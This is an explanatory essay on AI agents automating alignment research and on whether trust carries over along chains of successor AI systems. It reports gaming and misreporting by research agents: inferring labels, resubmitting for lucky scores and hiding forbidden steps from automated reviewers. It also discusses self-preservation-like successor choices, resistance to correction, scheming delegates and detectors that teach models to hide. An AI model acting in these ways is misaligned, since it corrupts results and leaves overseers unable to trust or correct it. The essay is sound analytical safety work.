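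An early experiment came closer to what a company would do. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on a version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet could write training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap in Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus. That solution used about 2,400 examples, while the developers of Tülu 3, an openly published model, used roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. However, Sonnet was trying to improve the same audit scores used in this comparison, and the audits covered only the ten failures, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace most of Anthropic's alignment training.

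### Thirty ideas from human researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 people to propose training methods. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea, and could use AI to search for papers and write up the proposal as long as the concept was their own. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and Chen's team turned each into code and scored it.

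The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. For three of these failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. One of the three was power seeking, which had only one human idea.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the human researchers couldn't improve their ideas. They submitted proposals without ever seeing a score, while the agents could find out what had gone wrong and try something else, about 150 times for each failure. Many good human ideas also fail at first, but their inventors usually get to fix them.

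The best of 150 scores also benefits from luck, because training and testing a model gives a slightly different result each time. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. Luck could raise the best human score much less, because there were at most seven human ideas for each failure and the team trained a model three times with each idea. The Petri audits don't have this problem, but the comparison with people used the benchmark scores.

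Chen and colleagues instead think the result supports dividing the work between people and agents. People would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents found. This is attractive because each agent cost about $4 an hour in AI use, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, while one human idea could cost $1,200. Neither figure includes the cost of the GPUs needed to test the methods.

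The 30 groups of agents that began with a human idea had no head start over the 30 that chose their own direction. The agents may not have needed an expert to suggest the next experiment, but they still depended on what experts had already published. All of them had read a survey of earlier research, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy followed an approach from one published paper. In one trial, removing the survey cut the share of the gap closed from 29% to 21%.

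Agents may need more guidance when there is less published work to draw on. In the weak-to-strong study, Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example received. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers.

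### Attempts to cheat

In both studies, some agents tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. In the weak-to-strong study, they found patterns that revealed many of the correct labels and found ways to learn others from the scoring system. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team tried to block the first ones. The team disqualified any such results it caught.

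Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by luck. In others, agents used training data that imitated the benchmarks or tried to hide a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. The team did not report any of the cheating attempts as its method for a failure.

The true number may be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on suspicious cases. The same model powered the agents, so it might share their blind spots. *Aligning Autoresearch*, published in late October 2026, tested whether research agents could find this kind of cheating and concluded that current ones weren't good enough at it. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A scheming researcher would try hard, so the low rate is weak evidence that the same checks would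 catch one.

### Two research questions without a score

Many research questions have no benchmark. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public. So the agents couldn't look up the answers, and people who had spent months on the same questions could judge the agents' work.

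One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, a topic close to alignment research. The other was how a model that works with tables of data could detect when new data no longer resembled its training data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for AI use and additional GPU credit. The original researchers scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

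The agents did all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis et al. had asked colleagues for predictions, and nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the original researchers' early ideas.

The two agents failed mainly because they made poor decisions about what to do next. The agent studying personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such method could exist, which one of the original researchers called "a huge leap". AI reviewers repeatedly criticized both agents' work, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research, and neither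 spent half of its $3,000 budget.

The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but mixed the most serious ones with minor complaints. This suggests that AI might be better at judging research than at doing it. But both papers were bad, so nobody could tell whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the main agents caught five false or misleading reports from assistants they had created. The agents were fairly honest and technically skilled but lacked the judgement that Greenblatt wants from a delegate, a problem that an overseer checking only for deception would likely have missed.

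This was a small test, and the judges knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The researchers reran one question with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw many of the same failures, although GPT-5.6 Sol found more realistic data and spent its whole budget in just over two days. The experiments didn't include the most capable models available, so newer agents may do better.

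### OpenAI's research intern

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements of how its staff used AI agents. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

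This is consistent with the test by Kirgis and colleagues. An intern can be useful without being able to run a research project, because someone else chooses the question and notices when the work goes wrong. The agents in that test had nobody to tell them to abandon a bad approach.

The agents have since needed less help. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, they completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 13% in March, and 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23%. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement might have come from people changing which tasks they gave the agents, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports.

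Success also varied with the type of work. TechRadar reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. OpenAI's staff complained that agents had poor research judgement and that work that looked finished could contain serious mistakes. Even so, by October the median researcher's daily use of agents would have cost $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

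OpenAI also asked its researchers where the important ideas behind two recent models came from. Infobae reports that those working on the first stage of training credited people with all the ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with an agent, and one had an idea that began to work only after the agent suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring, which are closer to alignment, still credited people with every idea they named for both models. One interviewee had no confidence that humans would keep this advantage for long.

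### Who provides the score

Anthropic calls the weak-to-strong problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has one objective measure of success. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty in alignment research to move from finding and testing ideas to designing good measures of success. Agents can search for solutions much faster than people, but they don't yet design these measures well on their own. *Aligning Autoresearch* examined how people and agents create benchmarks together and found that people were still crucial, particularly for coming up with ideas.

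Some failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. No experiment required agents to work out what alignment would mean for a superintelligence, or to judge from all the evidence whether a new system was scheming. Both are among the hard-to-supervise tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

Agents can use a score to improve capabilities too. In *Athanor* (October 2026), four agents took 104 hours and about $12,000 to train a small model to do well on six tasks. They combined known methods and raised its average score from 15.9 to 67.3. The version that the model's developer had trained to follow instructions scored 66.5. The same approach could let anyone with enough computing power train a model for any behaviour that a program can score, including behaviour that makes the model more dangerous.

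Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because alignment will take longer to test. Their agents could try about 150 methods for each failure because each method took only half an hour of training. But some serious failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days. If each trial took three days, five agents working in parallel would need three months to complete 150 trials.

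## Whether trust carries over to the systems the researchers build

Even if the delegate is trustworthy, finishes in time and produces sound research, somebody still has to use that research to build a more capable system, or decide that nobody should. People trust the delegate because it is an accurate copy of a known person, or because it has behaved well in a long series of tests. Neither reason applies to its successor. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that even a friendly AI system may build a more powerful one that replaces it, so the danger can come later.

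### Where inheritance ends

If the emulated researchers build an AI from scratch, rather than from a brain scan, they can't pass on their values by copying. Having their own scans doesn't solve this, because a researcher might know the strength of every connection in her brain without knowing which ones make her honest, let alone how to make a different kind of machine honest. The emulated researchers therefore face the original alignment problem, though with more time and labour than biological researchers have. The move from emulations to this kind of AI is Bostrom's second transition, and the case for emulation depends on how much safer the extra time and labour make it.

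Inheritance still helps in one respect. Decent researchers will try to report their failures and won't plant flaws in what they build, so the main remaining danger is an honest mistake. Fast emulations could also keep checking the work themselves, with the same trusted people judging each new AI system without help from the previous one. That would work until the systems became too capable for a human mind to judge at any speed.

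The emulations could instead make themselves more capable. Some of their values would survive, but Salamon and Shulman warned that edited brains can quickly become inhuman. Careful emulations might make one small change and study its effects for years of subjective time before designing the next. Eventually they might understand brains well enough to enhance themselves without further damage to their values. But they would have to make the early changes without that understanding, and a mind whose values had shifted might be content with the new ones. The project could revive a saved copy of the original person and ask her opinion. She would know her own values best, but she would struggle to follow the enhanced emulation's reasoning.

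### Each generation assesses the next

In the AI plan, the problem comes up again with every new system. In the chain that Bowkis and colleagues describe, each system helps assess the next, so humans first have to establish that Agent 0 isn't scheming. A mistake about Agent 0 could damage every later assessment. The hope is that each increase in ability is small enough for the current agents to handle.

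An overall safety assessment also has to look two generations ahead. Bowkis and colleagues note that if the next system will do alignment research, the assessment must estimate whether anyone will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the system after it. For example, Agent 6 might be harmless but write arguments so unfamiliar that nobody could tell whether Agent 7 was safe. Building Agent 6 would then make sense only if the project was prepared to stop there.

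*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, treats this problem as one case of *robust delegation*. Other cases include a human building an AI system and an agent that keeps learning until it is much smarter than its past self. Besides the risk of a malicious successor, the first agent may not fully understand itself or its goals, and so may be unable to specify what its successor should preserve.

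Logicians have studied an idealised version of the problem in which an agent activates a successor only if it can prove that the successor will achieve the goal. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system of ordinary strength cannot prove the general principle that everything it proves is true. So if a successor reasons in the same system as the agent, the agent can't justify activating it by proving that all its conclusions are true. The agent could do this for a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two ways to avoid this decline. Both give an infinite sequence of agents, each with a provable justification for activating the next, whose reasoning power never falls below a chosen level.

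So an endless chain of justified trust is possible in principle, at least for agents that work by proof, but nobody has comparable proofs about large trained models. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), researchers must recheck any guarantee after each change to the system that makes the improvements, because the new version may relax its standards for accepting successors.

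### The basin of good deference

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt hopes the chain will correct itself. He says AI systems are in a *basin of good deference* if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, without causing a catastrophe along the way. A system in the basin is like a ball in a bowl, which rolls back towards the centre after a small push but escapes after a large one. If the basin exists, humans don't have to make the first delegate perfect, only good enough to start inside it.

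The idea extends an older argument of Christiano's, quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, about *corrigible* systems, which accept correction. He argues that an agent usually prefers to build agents that share its own preferences, so if it has a distorted version of what its overseer wants, the distortion will probably persist or grow. A corrigible agent prefers to build agents that share the *overseer's* preferences, even if it hasn't fully learned them, so its mistakes about them needn't become permanent.

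Greenblatt thinks corrigibility is not enough. A delegate could sincerely want humans to be able to correct its successor and still misjudge when the successor was ready. The delegate also has to improve its successors' judgement faster than ordinary capability research would. His rough standard is that the outcome should be as acceptable as if relatively virtuous safety researchers had done the work. For comparison, he suggests imagining a diverse group of emulated human minds, although his plan is meant to do without emulations.

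If humans deferred only partly to the first delegate, they could make up for some of its weaknesses, such as poor strategy, but only while they could keep up with it and still knew which weaknesses to compensate for.

Greenblatt says it is unclear how the basin works, how easy it would be to reach, or whether it exists. He is fairly confident that something like it does, and is more worried that it will be very hard to reach. Without a basin, people could still rely on AI for other tasks, but not for making its successors trustworthy, so they would need some other end point, such as a long pause.

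Staying in the basin takes extra safety work. Greenblatt's *deference-goodness tax* is that work as a fraction of the effort needed to reach a given level of capability. Suppose a project could reach the next level of capability in six months if it did nothing else, and the tax is 50%. If both kinds of work draw on the same computers and AI labour, the whole job takes nine months. A rival that starts at the same point and does none of this safety work reaches that level three months earlier, so the careful project needs at least a three-month lead.

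A project can reduce the tax by accepting more risk, and Greenblatt expects the tax to become small eventually. But he thinks humans and the delegate may both be unable to measure trustworthiness well enough to know how large the tax should be. A delegate could try in good faith to stay in the basin and still drop the tax too soon.

### Ten steps

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether the chain corrects itself. Suppose that it takes ten generations to reach a safe superintelligence, and that the first step has a 5% chance of producing a system that people trust but shouldn't. If every step carries the same risk, the chance that all ten succeed is

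0.95^10 ≈ 0.60, or 60%.

If each generation instead halves the risk of the next step, the chance is

0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.90, or 90%.

In the second case, even an endless chain would succeed about 90% of the time, because the later risks quickly become tiny. With a constant 5% risk, a long enough chain almost certainly fails.

| Chance of failure at each step | Chance that all ten steps succeed |
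|---|---|
| 5% at first, then halving | 90% |
| 5% every time | 60% |
| 5% at first, then rising by a fifth each time | 24% |
| 1% at first, then 5% every time | 62% |
| 1% at first, then halving | 98% |

The last two rows apply to a project that starts with a more trustworthy delegate, perhaps an emulation. If its trustworthiness doesn't carry over to the systems it builds, cutting the first risk from 5% to 1% raises the chance of success by only two percentage points. If it does carry over, the total risk falls from about 10% to 2%.

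All these figures are invented, and they assume that each step's risk depends only on its place in the chain. If a single shared flaw caused every failure, the chain in the second row could succeed up to 95% of the time, but no later generation would be able to notice when it failed.

### Whether errors shrink or persist

Clymer defended the optimistic pattern in the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, using a plan that resembles emulation. Developers would train an AI system to imitate Yudkowsky working for three months. Copies of it would build an imitation that could work for six months, which would then build a twelve-month version. Eight doublings would extend the three months to 64 years.

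Clymer expected the objection that errors would build up along the way. He answered that they might if nobody watched for them, but that faithful imitations of a careful person would do so. These imitations could create a varied population, whose members would probably go wrong in different ways and could repair one another. Each new system would face tasks only slightly different from those on which its predecessors had tested it, so a sudden change in its behaviour would be surprising unless it had been faking. Clymer argued that humans could justifiably trust the later systems even though they could no longer restrain them.

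Yudkowsky objected that the plan fails at the first step, because a machine good enough to imitate him would start to reflect on itself and become dangerous. Clymer agreed that this could happen by default, and considers preventing it the main job for human researchers. Another commenter doubted that several three-month imitations could do six months of one person's work, since some reasoning can't be divided among people working in parallel. Clymer replied that he had chosen the scheme because it was easy to discuss. He instead expects AI systems to train smarter successors much as humans trained them, and to find safer methods later.

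A system could also fail at a new task without having faked anything. One commenter imagines putting a kind and well-behaved musician in charge of the economy. If he makes terrible decisions, his earlier kindness was still genuine, but he lacked the skill the new job required. Choosing a successor's values would likewise be a new job for the system.

The risk may also rise along the chain. Bowkis and colleagues argue that more capable agents produce research that is harder to check and have more ways to misbehave. The overseers improve too, but they have to improve faster than these problems grow. *Corrigibility Transformation* adds that many partially learned goals give an AI system a reason to avoid further changes to its goals. A slightly faulty system might then resist the correction that the ball-in-a-bowl picture relies on.

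Whether errors shrink may depend largely on how many the next generation finds. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of introducing a serious error, and that an error does no harm if the next generation finds it in time. If later systems find 80% of these errors, the chance of a harmful error falls to 1% per step, and ten steps succeed about 90% of the time. If they find only 20%, ten steps succeed about 66% of the time. Generations that share training data and methods are likely to share blind spots, which moves the success rate towards the lower figure.

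Some faults may pass between models in ways that nobody thinks to check. In a 2025 experiment described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers told a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained only on such numbers sometimes picked up the obsession, even though a reviewer reading all the training data would have found no mention of cats. The later paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that adjusts a model by training a small set of added parameters. If that is right, this kind of transfer may be less of a risk for developers who use other methods.

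Gradual drift could be just as hard to see. If each generation agrees with the one before on 99% of difficult moral cases, each step looks reassuring, but after ten generations, agreement with the original may be down to about 90%. *SAHOO* (2026), a method for monitoring AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, therefore compares each version with the initial one. This finds changes that comparing successive versions would miss, but it doesn't show whether a change is a mistake. Later systems should sometimes disagree with the first, because the first will have had faults.

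In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five openly available models on statements about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its goal or its family of related models. The training data contained no preferences or intentions. Models trained to identify with something that can exist in several copies became more willing to accept replacement by an identical system. Those trained to identify with their goal approved such a replacement 95% of the time, compared with 47% for untrained models. When given control over a successor, models trained on such identities tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.

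Christiano contrasted this pattern, in which an agent passes on what it has, faults included, with corrigibility. Hao and Ho's result shows that training which looks purely descriptive can change what a model chooses to pass on. They tested choices in short written scenarios, however, so the result doesn't show that a model would make the same choices in a real training run.

Competition between lines of AI systems could have a similar effect without any system intending it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models selection over many generations and finds that it favours full alignment if the rewards humans give aligned systems offset the disadvantage of being aligned. Without such rewards, alignment survives only because humans help aligned systems recover from occasional shocks, and the share of systems that are aligned can't exceed the chance of a shock divided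 by the size of that disadvantage. If the chance is 2% and the disadvantage is 0.2 on the model's scale, the share is at most 10%. The model is highly simplified, but it gives developers a reason to keep rewarding alignment in every generation.

Commenters on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* raised a practical test of whether the chain can correct itself, which arises when the current systems detect scheming in a successor. One commenter argued that training the successor until the warning disappears would probably just make it better at hiding. Another suggested using the detector only to reject models. Developers would discard the successor and train a new one by a different method, so the detector would never directly teach a model what to hide. This is safer, but if developers rejected enough models, they could still end up with one that the detector missed. The project would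 also have to be willing to discard its best system.

### The option to stop

The delegate doesn't have to build a successor. Salamon and Shulman allow for this, and so does Greenblatt. An honest delegate that understood the problem better than humans do could warn them before a successor existed, when stopping would still be relatively easy.

A delegate's advice about building a successor would be hard to judge. A scheming delegate might oppose a successor that would replace it, or recommend one that shared its goals. An emulated researcher might also not want a more capable machine to take her job. Developers who doubted their delegate could tell it to be very cautious about building successors. Greenblatt thinks this could compensate for some faults in the first delegate, but not for scheming or sufficiently bad judgement.

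A company might also ignore good advice. Greenblatt suggests that its leaders could think the AI was biased towards safety, or be more willing than the AI to take risks. They might prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk of AI takeover, to a 20% chance of building it with no risk. They could tell the delegate to proceed as fast as possible, which would lose much of the benefit of the delegate's wisdom.

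The company could even suppress the advice. A delegate that saw the situation clearly might tell staff that their employer had been reckless, and Greenblatt worries that the company would then train it to stop saying so. If the delegate were an emulation, the project could restore a copy saved before she formed the objection. Either method would damage the judgement that made the delegate worth consulting. The power to stop would be more secure if someone outside the company could hear the advice and act on it.

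Rivals can change what the right advice is. Suppose that building the successor carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If the project stops, there is a 50% chance that a rival builds a less safe system, with a 40% risk. Stopping then leaves a risk of

0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, or 20%,

so even an honest delegate might recommend going ahead. If it could first reduce the rival's chance to 20%, through an agreement for example, the risk from stopping would fall to 8% and the advice would reverse. Greenblatt accepts that a project may sometimes reduce overall risk by building systems beyond the level at which it can be confident of their alignment. The trouble is that the rival can make the same calculation, and each project's progress then becomes the other's reason to continue.

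People also disagree about where to stop. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* suggests that the right point might be just before humans hand over the research, because early successes could make them complacent and leave little margin for a sudden failure. Greenblatt would prefer more time, but he warns against delaying the hand-off while capabilities keep growing, since the company would then have more dangerous systems without having prepared a delegate it could trust. Stopping before the hand-off would therefore give little protection unless the company also stopped training more capable systems.
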